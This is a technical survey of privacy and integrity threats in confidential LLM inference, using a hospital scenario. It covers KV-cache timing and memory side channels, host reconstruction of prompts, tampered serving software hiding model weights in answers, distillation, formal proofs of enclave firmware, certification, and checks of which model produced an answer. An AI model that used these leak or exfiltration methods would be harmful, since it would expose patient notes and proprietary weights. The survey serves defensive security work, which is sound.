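Phi-4's low count does not show that it was protected, because the other customer's state had already been loaded every time. The fault is a missing permission check, which attestation would not reveal. The server has to tie each saved state to its owner, or the operator has to leave the feature off.

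Ibrahim and colleagues also searched the server's memory after 12 customers had used it in turn, and found readable prompts from 11 of them. Wiping selected buffers removed 69 per cent of the leftover text, but prompts from 11 customers remained. Clearing the KV cache changed the average response time by less than 0.6 per cent, so the hard part is finding every copy. An enclave stops the host from reading this leftover text, but a bug that let one customer read the server's memory could still expose notes from patients whose summaries were finished long ago.

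The timing signal is weaker on a busy server. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) tested a vLLM server while real users were sending requests. Without extra load, the cached request in a pair was faster 79 per cent of the time. Two artificial users sending constant requests reduced this to 63 per cent, and adding more made no clear further difference. The drop also appeared on a second system with two GPUs, but two trials with other serving software were inconclusive.

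A busy server is still a poor defence, because a majority vote over nine comparisons raises accuracy from 63 per cent to about 80 if the errors are independent. Earlier attacks did much better under their own conditions. Abu Bakar reports that one recovered the exact text in 62 per cent of cases in a medical setting.

Separate caches for each customer stop the leak, but shared text must then be computed again for each one. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that such defences raised the median wait for the first token by about 45 per cent on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load, and several-fold on smaller models as load rose. SafeKV, an earlier system, separates only the text that a classifier marks as sensitive, so any sensitive text the classifier misses stays exposed. Abu Bakar cites reported results in which SafeKV's success rate against attacks averaged above 94 per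 cent and, on one large model, the added wait fell from 50 to 12 per cent.

Mirage keeps the shared cache but disguises the timing. Each test of the cache reveals only a few bits, so an attacker has to try many continuations of the same opening text to learn a long secret. A ten-digit patient number contains about 33 bits, so learning it takes at least 33 yes-or-no answers, and usually many more because most guesses are wrong. Mirage counts these continuations. Once a sensitive opening has too many, the gateway delays replies so that cached text seems to take as long as new text, and the GPU does other work in the meantime.

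In Yan and Zhang's own tests, Mirage made three known attacks little better than guessing and handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches. It doesn't hide the timing of the first few attempts, so it protects a long secret much better than a yes-or-no fact. The hospital should probably insist on its own cache. Patient notes rarely begin with the same text as another customer's prompts, and the service can still share the cached values for its public instructions.

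### Watching from the host

The cloud provider can observe more than any customer, because its hypervisor manages the memory and processor caches that the CVM uses. The provider can't read the hospital's note, but it may be able to see which memory addresses the CVM accesses while processing the note.

The most revealing memory addresses are those the tokenizer reads as it converts text into numbers for the model. It splits each word into characters, then joins them into longer pieces by looking up pairs in a table. The tokenizer's tables stay in the same place while the server runs, so a host that has worked out their layout can match each address to an entry. If the host could distinguish all the entries in a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, one lookup would reveal up to 17 bits, enough to identify the token.

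*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that a host can come close to this on Intel's TDX. The host used Intel's functions for managing a CVM's memory to find which 4 KB page the CVM was visiting. Timing effects in the shared caches narrowed this to one of the 64 blocks in the page, which gives up to 6 more bits of information. The text reconstructed from a single recording of each prompt was on average 91.5 per cent similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 per cent for Gemma 3.

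Hornetz and colleagues point out that a confidential GPU doesn't help, because the CPU handles the text first. Their attack needs no physical access and no flaw like StackWarp. It worked on all three generations of Intel server processor they tested. They fixed the processors' speed and gave each CVM one virtual processor, which produced cleaner recordings than a busy server would, but a dishonest provider could arrange similar conditions.

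Intel excludes this kind of leak from its threat model and leaves software developers to deal with it. AMD's notice about the research, *TDXRay*, likewise classes the techniques as known and out of scope for its own processors. In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues warned the companies that rely on confidential computing for private inference, including Apple, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Developers can hide the addresses with oblivious RAM, which rearranges memory so that the sequence of accesses no longer depends on the data. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer this way and considered the slowdown acceptable, because generating the answer takes much longer than reading the text. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *OTRO*, where they found that even a tuned version made the tokenizer about 19 times slower and tripled the average wait for the first token. Both judgements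 can be right, since a delay that is short compared with the time taken to generate a long answer may still annoy someone waiting for it to begin.

OTRO uses an older and simpler form of oblivious RAM. It stores the table in a secret shuffled order and fetches each entry at most once per shuffle. If the tokenizer needs the same entry again, OTRO takes it from a small private store and fetches a dummy entry, so the host sees only random-looking fetches. After a certain number of fetches, OTRO has to reshuffle the whole table, which is slow. Because the tokenizer never changes its tables, OTRO can keep several shuffled copies and rebuild the used ones in the background. It also splits a long prompt into chunks, so that the GPU can process one while the processor converts the next.

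On a TDX machine with an H100, Lee and colleagues report no added delay for prompts of realistic length with three of their four models. The extra copies take up memory, and the prompt's length remains visible unless the service pads the prompt. OTRO also protects the step that turns the model's output back into text, which would otherwise expose the summary as well as the note.

A service that runs the whole model on the processor has more to protect. *I Know What You Said* (2025) reports that processor caches can reveal both the input and the output of a local model, in part because the model looks up a list of numbers for each token. Protecting the tokenizer alone would leave this lookup exposed. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists such leaks among six open problems for confidential AI.

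### Copying data and models through the answers

An ordinary user sees no memory addresses and may learn nothing from timing, but does receive the model's answers. The hospital is therefore a possible adversary for the model company. If someone had tampered with the serving software, it could hide parts of the model's weights in the summaries, and the hospital could collect them.

The measure from the start of this section gives an upper bound. A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens is 2¹⁷ tokens, so an answer of 500 tokens carries at most

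500 × log₂ 131,072 = 500 × 17 = 8,500 bits

A model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each contains 1.12 trillion bits. Sending them all would take about 130 million summaries, or 36 years at 10,000 summaries a day. A thief might accept weights rounded to 4 bits each, which would cut this to about 33 million summaries and nine years. Several customers working together could divide the work.

The real rate would be much lower than 17 bits per token, because the summaries have to make sense and the software could choose only among tokens that fit. If four tokens fitted at each position, an answer would carry 2 bits per token, or 1,000 bits, and leaking the full-size weights would take more than a billion answers. Checking answers against the stated model's expected output would reduce the rate further. The company can also limit how many answers each customer receives, although a strict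 limit hinders honest customers.

None of this protects a patient record, because the record is so small. A single 500-token answer can contain a 300-token note in plain text. Ordinary-looking text that hides only 2 bits per token could carry a ten-digit patient number in 17 tokens. One such answer is enough to leak patient data between two hospitals, which Mica's strict setting is meant to prevent.

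A customer can also copy a model without any tampering, through distillation, which means collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. The figure of 130 million answers doesn't apply here, because the copy only has to behave like the original and can have completely different weights. Someone who wanted only a good summariser would probably need far fewer. The protections Huang and colleagues designed for Talaria's weights cover the messages between the CVM and the GPUs, but not what a customer learns from the answers.

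Confidential inference makes this copying harder to notice, because an operator who can't read the prompts can't look for suspicious ones. A program inside the enclave could look for them, but the hospital would then have to trust that program with its notes. Limiting the number of requests still works, since the operator doesn't need to read the prompts to count them, and Apple's one-time tokens show that this can be done even when users are anonymous.

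Compartments reduce several of these leaks. If each hospital has its own model realm and cache, no other customer can time its prompts or receive its text. If a small gateway is the only component on the network, it can pad and delay every message, while Mica hides the details of other interactions with the host. The host still manages the pages and processor caches that every compartment uses, so the tokenizer needs its own protection wherever it runs.

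The service has to return answers, which is safe for the notes as long as each answer goes only to the hospital that supplied them. It is riskier for the weights, because the software could hide weight data in a summary and so pass it to the hospital, the party the model company wants to keep the weights from.

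## Machine-checked proofs and product certificates for the trusted code

Padding and separate caches don't help if a bug in the underlying firmware lets the host read the hospital's memory. Attestation identifies the firmware's version but doesn't show that the code is correct. Tests provide evidence only for the cases someone tried. A machine-checked proof covers every case within a mathematical model of the system. People write the proof, and a program called a proof assistant, such as Coq or Isabelle, checks each step.

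### Noninterference

Suppose two copies of a machine differ only in a note inside the hospital's enclave, which records a positive HIV test in one copy and a negative test in the other. If the host gives both machines the same commands and always observes the same thing from both, it can't learn the result. A proof of noninterference shows that this holds for every possible pair of secrets and every sequence of commands.

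Write s ~ t if states s and t look the same to the host, which means that everything it can read has the same value in both. Let step(s, a) be the state that follows s after action a. The theorem is then:

if s ~ t, then step(s, a) ~ step(t, a) for every action a

Two states that look alike still look alike after one action. The theorem then applies to each new pair in turn, so the states still look alike after a run of any length.

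Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates a confidentiality violation with two machines that each have a public and a private register. Suppose both public registers hold 0, while the private registers hold 0 and 1. Each machine runs a program that sets its public register to 1 if its private register holds 1. The public registers then differ, so an observer can work out the private values even though the program never copied them.

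A useful service has to release something, if only an encrypted summary, so proof writers list the permitted releases, called declassifications, and prove that nothing else gets out. If the list permits too much, the note can leak even though the theorem is true.

### From the code to the theorem

A proof about firmware needs a model of the processor, which describes how each instruction changes memory and registers. It also needs a specification of what each firmware operation should do. For example, Amazon's specification says that if a virtual processor sends a request to turn itself on, the firmware returns an error and changes nothing else, because the processor must already be on to send the request. The engineers prove that the code matches the specification, then that any system matching the specification has the security property.

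Whatever the proof's model leaves out becomes an assumption. If the model contains no clock or cache, two runs that differ only in timing count as identical, so the tokenizer attack described earlier wouldn't contradict the theorem. The hardware must also behave as modelled. StackWarp relied on an undocumented configuration bit, and a proof based on AMD's documentation would not have covered it.

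### Arm's realm firmware

In *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) verified an early prototype of the RMM and the Monitor, about 4,300 lines of C and assembly. They could not use standard noninterference because the host may take back a realm's memory without permission and overwrite it. CCA makes this safe by stopping the realm if it tries to use the missing page, so the realm never computes on altered data.

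The researchers instead described an ideal machine in which every realm has its own memory and registers. They proved that a realm on the real machine, where everything shares the same hardware, always reads the same data as it would on the ideal one. Six rules define the exceptions, such as when a realm writes to memory that the host can read. The description of the ideal machine takes up about 200 lines of Coq, and a sceptic can concentrate on those to see exactly what the theorem guarantees.

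The work exposed several bugs. The prototype failed to clear some registers before returning control to the hypervisor, so fragments of a realm's data could have leaked to the host. Another bug let the hypervisor prepare two pages for the same address in a realm and swap them, so a service could read data it had never written. A third arose because Arm processors may perform memory writes out of program order. While deleting a virtual processor, the firmware could lower its count of remaining processors before it cleared the old entry, and another core could then reuse the list too soon. A test would catch this only if two cores happened to reach that point at the wrong moment.

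The proof does not cover side channels, physical attacks, induced hardware errors, denial of service, some start-up code or the cryptographic library used for attestation. Li and colleagues also assume that a virtual machine does not reveal its own data, on purpose or by accident. The proof concerns isolation between realms, so the theorem would still hold if the model server posted the hospital's notes on a public website. Mica's channel limits address that problem.

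Outsiders can check the result using VeriGu's public code repository, *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, which contains the Coq proofs and instructions for running them.

### VeriSMo

*VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) verifies a monitor that runs at the most privileged level inside an AMD CVM. It manages keys, measures software and decides which memory pages are private. The tool Verus checks the monitor's Rust code using an automatic solver.

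The main difficulty was that the hypervisor can interrupt the monitor at any point and change the state of the hardware. Zhou and colleagues split the proof in two. One part models the hardware and everything the hypervisor might do, and shows that the CVM stays protected if the monitor meets certain conditions at each hardware operation. The other part shows that the monitor's code meets those conditions.

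They also proved that secrets do not flow into public values. A program could break this rule directly, by copying whether a secret number is odd into a public variable, or indirectly, by calling one function for odd numbers and another for even ones. Their definition also requires that the sequence of memory accesses not depend on secrets. This rules out the kind of leak that exposed the tokenizer, but only in the monitor's code. The tokenizer would run in the less privileged part of the CVM, where the proof doesn't apply.

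While working on the proof, Zhou and colleagues identified a subtle requirement for confidentiality that AMD had overlooked in its own monitor, SVSM. They trust the processor and a cryptographic library that others had verified, and their proof does not cover physical attacks or denial of service.

VeriSMo's theorem also depends on AMD's restricted interrupt mode, which lets the host inject only one kind of interrupt and so blocks false interrupts like those in the Ahoi attacks. Mainstream Linux did not support this mode as of version 6.8, so the researchers used Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor and a modified Linux guest. A hospital that ran the monitor without this mode could not rely on the proof.

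### CHERI's instruction set

The CHERI proof concerns the design of a processor and not a piece of firmware. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, describes the work on Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor. The property is called capability monotonicity. If R(s) is the set of capabilities that the running code can reach in state s, and the code runs until state s′ without passing control to another security domain, then

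R(s′) ⊆ R(s)

For the text parser in the earlier example, this means no sequence of instructions can extend its pointer beyond the one note. The proof covers arbitrary programs, including malicious ones, but it doesn't show that the service gave the parser the right pointer.

The researchers started from Arm's specification of the instruction set, which came to 210,000 lines in Isabelle. To keep the proof manageable, they reduced the property to two local rules. Every capability an instruction writes must derive legally from the instruction's inputs, and every memory access must have a capability that authorises it. They found three issues in the specification that would have broken monotonicity, and Arm fixed them before manufacture.

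The specification doesn't describe timing or power consumption, so the proof can't address side channels. The proof assumes that instructions run one at a time and that the mapping from virtual to physical addresses stays fixed. It also covers only the design, and the researchers consider a proof that the Morello chip implements that design correctly to be beyond the state of the art.

Enclaves built on CHERI do not come with a complete proof either. *CHERI-TrEE* (Van Strydonck, Noorman and colleagues, 2023) uses capabilities to build enclaves for small embedded processors, and argues that they are isolated in what it calls an abstract discussion. lowRISC's *CHERI-Mocha Secure Enclave* describes an open-source chip design due in 2028, which the project promises to verify to a commercial standard. In the chip industry, that usually means extensive testing.

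### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon has put a verified component into a commercial cloud. The Nitro Isolation Engine runs beneath the rest of Amazon's hypervisor on servers with its Graviton5 processor. The hypervisor still controls which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it must call the engine to carry out any operation that touches a customer's memory or registers. This left Amazon with a much smaller program to verify.

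In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced separate theorems for confidentiality and integrity. The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference with permitted releases. The integrity theorem establishes that an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other unchanged. The engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust to make it easier to reason about. They also proved that the verified operations always finish and never overrun memory.

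Amazon has so far proved less than InfoQ (2026) suggests when it describes the result as mathematically proven isolation between virtual machines. At a conference in 2026, Chong, Dockins and colleagues said that the proofs covered the main calls for managing virtual machines, power management and some of the handling of memory faults, but not yet the management of PCI devices and virtual interrupts. GPUs are PCI devices, so the unfinished part would matter a great deal for a large model. Partial proofs are common in this field. For example, *ACE* (2025), a confidential-computing system for embedded RISC-V processors, has a proof of memory safety for a core part of its code. Memory safety rules out buffer overflows, but a memory-safe monitor could still give the host access to the wrong page.

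Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* lists a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware among the proof's assumptions. Amazon addresses side channels with a sensible design rule that isn't part of the theorem. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, customers' virtual machines never share level 1 and level 2 caches or run on the same core's threads at once.

| System | Property | Scale of the work | Faults reported | Notable exclusions |
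|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm CCA firmware | Realms behave as if they had separate hardware | 20,600 lines of Coq | Leaked registers, swapped pages, write ordering and others | Side channels, physical attacks, cryptographic library |
| VeriSMo | Correct behaviour, controlled flow of secrets, protection of the CVM | About 6 minutes to check on 32 cores | A requirement AMD's monitor had missed | Physical attacks, denial of service |
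| CHERI on Morello | Code cannot widen its access | About 54,500 lines of proof, 37,000 of them generated; 24 person-months after 23 of preparation | Three issues that broke the property | Timing, power, concurrency, the physical chip |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Correct behaviour, confidentiality and integrity | 330,000 lines of models and proofs | None in Amazon's announcements | Compiler and hardware faults; device handling not yet covered |

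The line counts are a poor guide to the strength of each result, because some include the model of the system and others cover only the proof.

The main weakness of Amazon's result for the hospital is that outsiders can't yet repeat it. Saidi says Amazon plans to make the source code and proofs available to third parties. Even then, the hospital would need a reproducible build to check that the attested program was built from the source code covered by the proofs.

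### When the firmware changes

A proof applies to one version of the code. Columbia Engineering reports that researchers need to adapt the Arm proof whenever the firmware changes, and that they are working on ways to do so faster.

Some changes only require more proof, but CAEC's shared memory would make part of Li and colleagues' theorem false. Their proof relies on each granule of realm data belonging to one realm at one address, so that only that realm can see a change to the granule's contents. CAEC deliberately maps the same granule into two realms, so a change made by the gateway becomes visible to the model. Someone would have to write a new theorem stating that only realms approved by both owners can see the shared contents, and add a declassification rule for those contents. They would then need to prove that the firmware checks each approval correctly and withdraws access when asked.

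Mica would need further proofs about how the firmware follows channels and blocks events, which its Alloy model doesn't cover. The RMM has also grown, from about 3,500 lines in the verified version to about 29,000 in the version CAEC extended. Different ways of counting may explain some of that gap, but carrying the 2022 proof over to current firmware would clearly take a lot of work.

The Morello team shows that proofs can keep up with a changing design. Arm sent the team a new version of the specification each week, and its automation was good enough to keep the proof current. Amazon also plans to maintain its proofs as it adds features. Its total grew from 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 when Graviton5 became generally available in June 2026. A builder who adds memory sharing to verified firmware should therefore plan for the proof work along with the code, and treat the feature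 as unverified until the new proof is finished.

### Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3

Product certification relies on a laboratory's examination. Under Common Criteria, an international standard, the vendor writes a security target that names the product version, the threats it should resist and the conditions it needs. An accredited laboratory reviews the design, repeats some of the vendor's tests and looks for exploitable weaknesses. A national authority issues the certificate.

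Many Common Criteria certificates give an assurance level from 1 to 7. The level describes how thoroughly the product was examined, so a product with a higher level may protect against fewer threats. Only level 7 requires a formally verified design, which is not a proof about every line of code. The conditions assumed in the security target matter as much as the level. If they include a locked room with trusted staff, the certificate is not evidence that the product is protected against a technician with a memory interposer.

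FIPS 140-3 is a narrower standard that the US and Canadian governments use for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages and stores keys. A laboratory tests whether the approved algorithms give correct results and examines the module's self-tests, key handling and, at the higher of the standard's four levels, physical protection. The certificate applies to particular versions of the module, running on the tested platforms with the required settings.

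A cryptographic module's certificate doesn't cover the whole service that uses the module. Suppose the hospital's gateway encrypts summaries with a certified module. The certificate is good evidence that the encryption works, but the gateway could still write the unencrypted note to a log before calling the module. A key management service could also keep its keys in a certified module and release them without checking an attestation report. In the earlier scenario, the intruder who edited the model company's key policy would have obtained the weights even if every cryptographic operation had been flawless. No laboratory examined the model server, the channels between compartments or the rules for releasing keys.

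Security updates can force a choice between running the certified version and running the patched one. If the laboratory examined firmware version 29 and the StackWarp patch arrived in version 31, the certified version is still vulnerable. Vendors can have an update assessed, but this takes time. The hospital should normally install the patch first, unless a regulation requires it to wait.

A claim that a confidential-computing product is "certified" needs checking against the public registers. NIST, the US standards agency, lists validated cryptographic modules, and the Common Criteria portal lists evaluated products. For a service on TDX or SEV-SNP with an NVIDIA GPU, the hospital would have to look up each processor, firmware version and cryptographic module separately, because a certificate for one does not cover the others. Old brochures are especially unreliable in late 2026 because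 NIST scheduled the remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026. US agencies should not use modules on that list for new purchases.

Companies also commission reviews that produce neither a proof nor a product certificate. Saidi cites NCC Group's examination of the wider Nitro System as independent support for Amazon's approach. AWS says the review considered claims about, for example, whether an employee could deploy code directly onto a host. The review addresses a risk that the isolation proof leaves out, but the hospital has to rely on the reviewers' judgement, whereas it could rerun a published proof on its own computer.

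## Checking that an answer came from the stated model

Even fully verified firmware runs whichever model the company loads. To know where a summary came from, the hospital needs a certificate for a more specific claim: that the output y came from running weights with hash h on the input x, under stated sampling settings. In symbols:

y = F(W, x, s, r), where H(W) = h

F is the serving program and W is the set of weights. The settings s include the temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely words, and r is the seed from which the program generates its random choices. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call this property computational integrity.

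A dishonest provider could compress the weights to save money, add hidden instructions to the input, or try different seeds until it gets an answer it likes. Honest mistakes can also make the claim false. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a comparison of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool use was only 61 to 72 per cent similar to the reference version's. It also describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the service from choosing the most likely words, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

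### A signature from the enclave

In the enclave method, the loader accepts only weights whose hash is h, and the attestation report includes the public half of a signing key created in the enclave. For each request, the enclave hashes the note and the summary and signs both hashes together with h, the settings and the seed. The hospital checks the report once and the signature on every summary.

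This works with ordinary models and ordinary random sampling, and it adds little overhead beyond that of confidential mode. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, served Llama-3-8B on one H100 and found that confidential mode reduced throughput by 2.9 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15 per cent with one. Signing two short hashes takes very little time compared with generating a summary.

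Someone with a stolen attestation key could sign answers as if they came from a model that never ran. Bugs in the approved program don't invalidate the signature, so an enclave with a sampling bug like the one Anthropic had would still sign the garbled answers.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital no longer has to trust the chip maker. The proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation followed stated rules, and it reveals nothing else about the secret values involved. The hospital can check it without having the weights or repeating the computation.

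The company starts with a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights, such as the root of a hash tree.

The company also rewrites the model as an arithmetic circuit, a long list of equations between whole numbers. Suppose one step multiplies the inputs 4 and 5 by the weights 3 and 2, adds the results to get 22, then divides by 8 and drops the remainder. The circuit expresses this as

3·4 + 2·5 = 8q + t, with 0 ≤ t < 8

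Only q = 2 and t = 6 fit. However, proof systems calculate modulo a prime, which can let a dishonest prover use other values. Modulo 31, q = 10 and t = 4 also fit, because 84 and 22 leave the same remainder when divided by 31. So the circuit must limit the size of q as well. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) works out such limits for every step of a language model, using a prime of about 2.1 billion. Functions that are awkward to write as equations, such as the exponentials in softmax, become lookups in fixed tables.

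To make the proof, the company runs the model, records every intermediate value and commits to the whole record. It then has to show that all the equations hold, without sending them all. In a simple version, let e₁ to eₙ be the errors in the n equations, all zero if the company was honest. A random number ρ combines them into one equation:

e₁ + e₂ρ + e₃ρ² + … + eₙρⁿ⁻¹ = 0

If any error is not zero, at most n − 1 values of ρ satisfy this equation. In Sable, ρ can take about 2¹²⁴ values, so an error is extremely unlikely to pass. The company can't choose a ρ that hides an error, because it has to calculate ρ by hashing its commitments. A procedure called sumcheck then reduces the combined equation to a few values, which the company reveals with evidence that they match the commitments.

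The hospital recalculates the random numbers and checks them against the commitments. Solberg puts the chance of cheating successfully at about 2⁻¹⁰³ per round of the protocol.

### Proving times and proof sizes

Early systems handled only small models. Solberg reports that zkGPT took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor to prove a run of GPT-2. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so many machines can share the work. Its proofs are about 6.9 KB per layer at GPT-2's scale. Proofs now exist for much larger models.

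| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s on one core |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s of GPU time | 18.8 MB | 17 s on 24 threads |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The three systems used different hardware and covered different lengths of text, so the table doesn't rank them. The FlashProve time is an average. Solberg notes that FlashProve works in batches of 24 requests, and a batch would take nearly four minutes at its reported speed.

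Sable covers a whole reply in one proof, whereas an older estimate assumes separate work for every token. That estimate, which Karvonen and colleagues repeat, is that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would need 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving.

Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving across the tests, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's comparison,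 an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

FlashProve hides the model's weights, but each Sable proof reveals some information about them. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, so he recommends Sable for open models and for auditors who can handle proofs of 106 to 477 MiB. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

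### What the proof leaves out

Both systems prove that an answer came from a whole-number version of the model, which doesn't always choose the same words as the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely token as the standard version at 86.3 per cent of positions. Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A hospital that had tested the original model would need to repeat its tests on the whole-number version.

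FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context, so a long patient history wouldn't fit. It works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token, and it doesn't cover random sampling. Solberg adds that by default a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows the text, and that a reply someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. He works for MoonMath.ai, which built Sable, a system that checks both sampling and where a reply stops.

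Errors could also come from the software. The FlashProve team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that a slow verifier accepts only valid statements. The fast verifier for everyday use agreed with it on every test, but has no such proof. The team also warns that its paper, Lean description and working code may not match exactly. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy the system.

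A larger drawback for the hospital is that the machine making the proof still handles the note in readable form, because "zero-knowledge" refers to what the person checking the proof learns. To keep the note from the cloud provider, the company would have to run the prover in an enclave. A forged attestation report could then expose the note but could not make a false answer pass the check. This might be slow, because FlashProve moves the weights through the GPU in segments. At the transfer speeds that Asad and Grunseid measured, 400 billion weights of 4 bits each would take about 57 seconds to cross the encrypted link, compared with 4 seconds in ordinary mode.

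Proving only part of the computation would save time but weaken the guarantee. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen layers and includes a run with Llama-2-70B, although most of its timings come from single runs. If a cheat altered one of 80 layers and the hospital checked eight at random, it would catch the change only 10 per cent of the time.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the company commits to every intermediate value, then reveals the values along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4. But the revealed data includes some of the weights, so the method is poorly suited to a secret model.

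### Why honest machines disagree

A verifier who has the weights can run the model again instead of checking a proof. Comparing the two answers is harder than it sounds because computers don't always give the same result for the same input.

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

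The order in which a GPU does its calculations depends on its design, its software and how many requests it is handling at once. Changing the order changes the results only slightly, but if two words are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks. Every later word then depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same Qwen model, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with their own copies of two models on 100 prompts, and none of the answers matched exactly.

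Batch-invariant kernels are GPU programs that prevent this by adding numbers in the same order however busy the server is. A verifier with the same model, software and type of GPU can then require an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues expect tolerant comparisons to remain necessary, because companies use different GPUs and write their own faster programs.

### TOPLOC

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values instead of its words. After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer, because rounding disturbs large values least. It encodes their positions and sizes as the coefficients of a polynomial and sends these 258 bytes with the answer.

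The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating the answer token by token. It then compares the resulting values with the provider's. In the usual 16-bit format, it rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale. It also rejects the answer if the values' remaining digits differ too much on average.

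When the model and prompt were unchanged, runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatches. Swapping the model caused at least 125, and adding a hidden instruction to the prompt caused at least 67. One such instruction told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement when someone asked about health. Ong and colleagues set thresholds that gave no false alarms and missed none of the changes they tested. They chose these thresholds after analysing the errors in their own experiments, so the results may not be as good for other models.

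Compression to 8 bits was much harder to distinguish from rounding in an honest run. A provider could also generate the summary with a cheaper model, then run the text once through the stated model to get the right internal values. The summary would pass the check even though the stated model did not generate it.

### DiFR

DiFR prevents this trick by checking the choice of each word. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number gᵢ to the model's score ℓᵢ for each possible token and taking the highest total:

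zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

T is the temperature. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same random numbers and should almost always pick the same token. If their tokens differ, the verifier subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest total.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 8.31 for "penicillin" and 8.29 for "amoxicillin", and the provider wrote "amoxicillin". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.02, but probably not a gap of 3. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from machines it trusts. Karvonen and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test and assume the provider is honest unless the average gap is larger than rounding can explain.

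The DiFR tests covered three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with about a million tokens for each configuration, and allowed false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values, much as TOPLOC does.

| What the provider changed | Tokens needed when checking word choices | Tokens needed when checking internal values |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | About 300 | 2 to 4 |
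| KV cache compressed to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | About 4 to 20 |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 | Cannot detect |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand, with matching hardware | Cannot detect |

One 200-token summary is therefore too short to detect even the 4-bit version reliably, but a few summaries would be enough. Small changes take longer to detect because a slightly altered model often produces the same tokens as the original, with more than 95 per cent matching. The basic score could not reliably detect the change in temperature for Qwen3-30B-A3B on a mixture of GPU types. A score that gave more weight to rare large gaps worked better.

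In the first version, the provider's only extra work is sharing the seed. But the verifier needs a suitable GPU, the weights and the note, so both the hospital and the model company must trust it with their secrets. The verifier could also run in a second enclave, but the hospital would then be relying on hardware again.

### How many answers to check

Nobody needs to recompute every answer to catch a provider that cheats regularly. If a fraction f of answers is false and a verifier checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

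1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of answers are false and the verifier checks 300, the chance of finding at least one false answer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. For a large service, this chance hardly depends on the total number of answers, so 300 checks are as informative for a million answers as for a hundred thousand. If only 0.1 per cent are false, 300 checks find one 26 per cent of the time, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 3,000 checks.

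The provider must not know in advance which answers the verifier will check. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC to check work from untrusted computers. Validators can check a random selection, then reward valid work and penalise invalid work. Cheating on any of the work is risky because the operators don't know which parts the validators will check.

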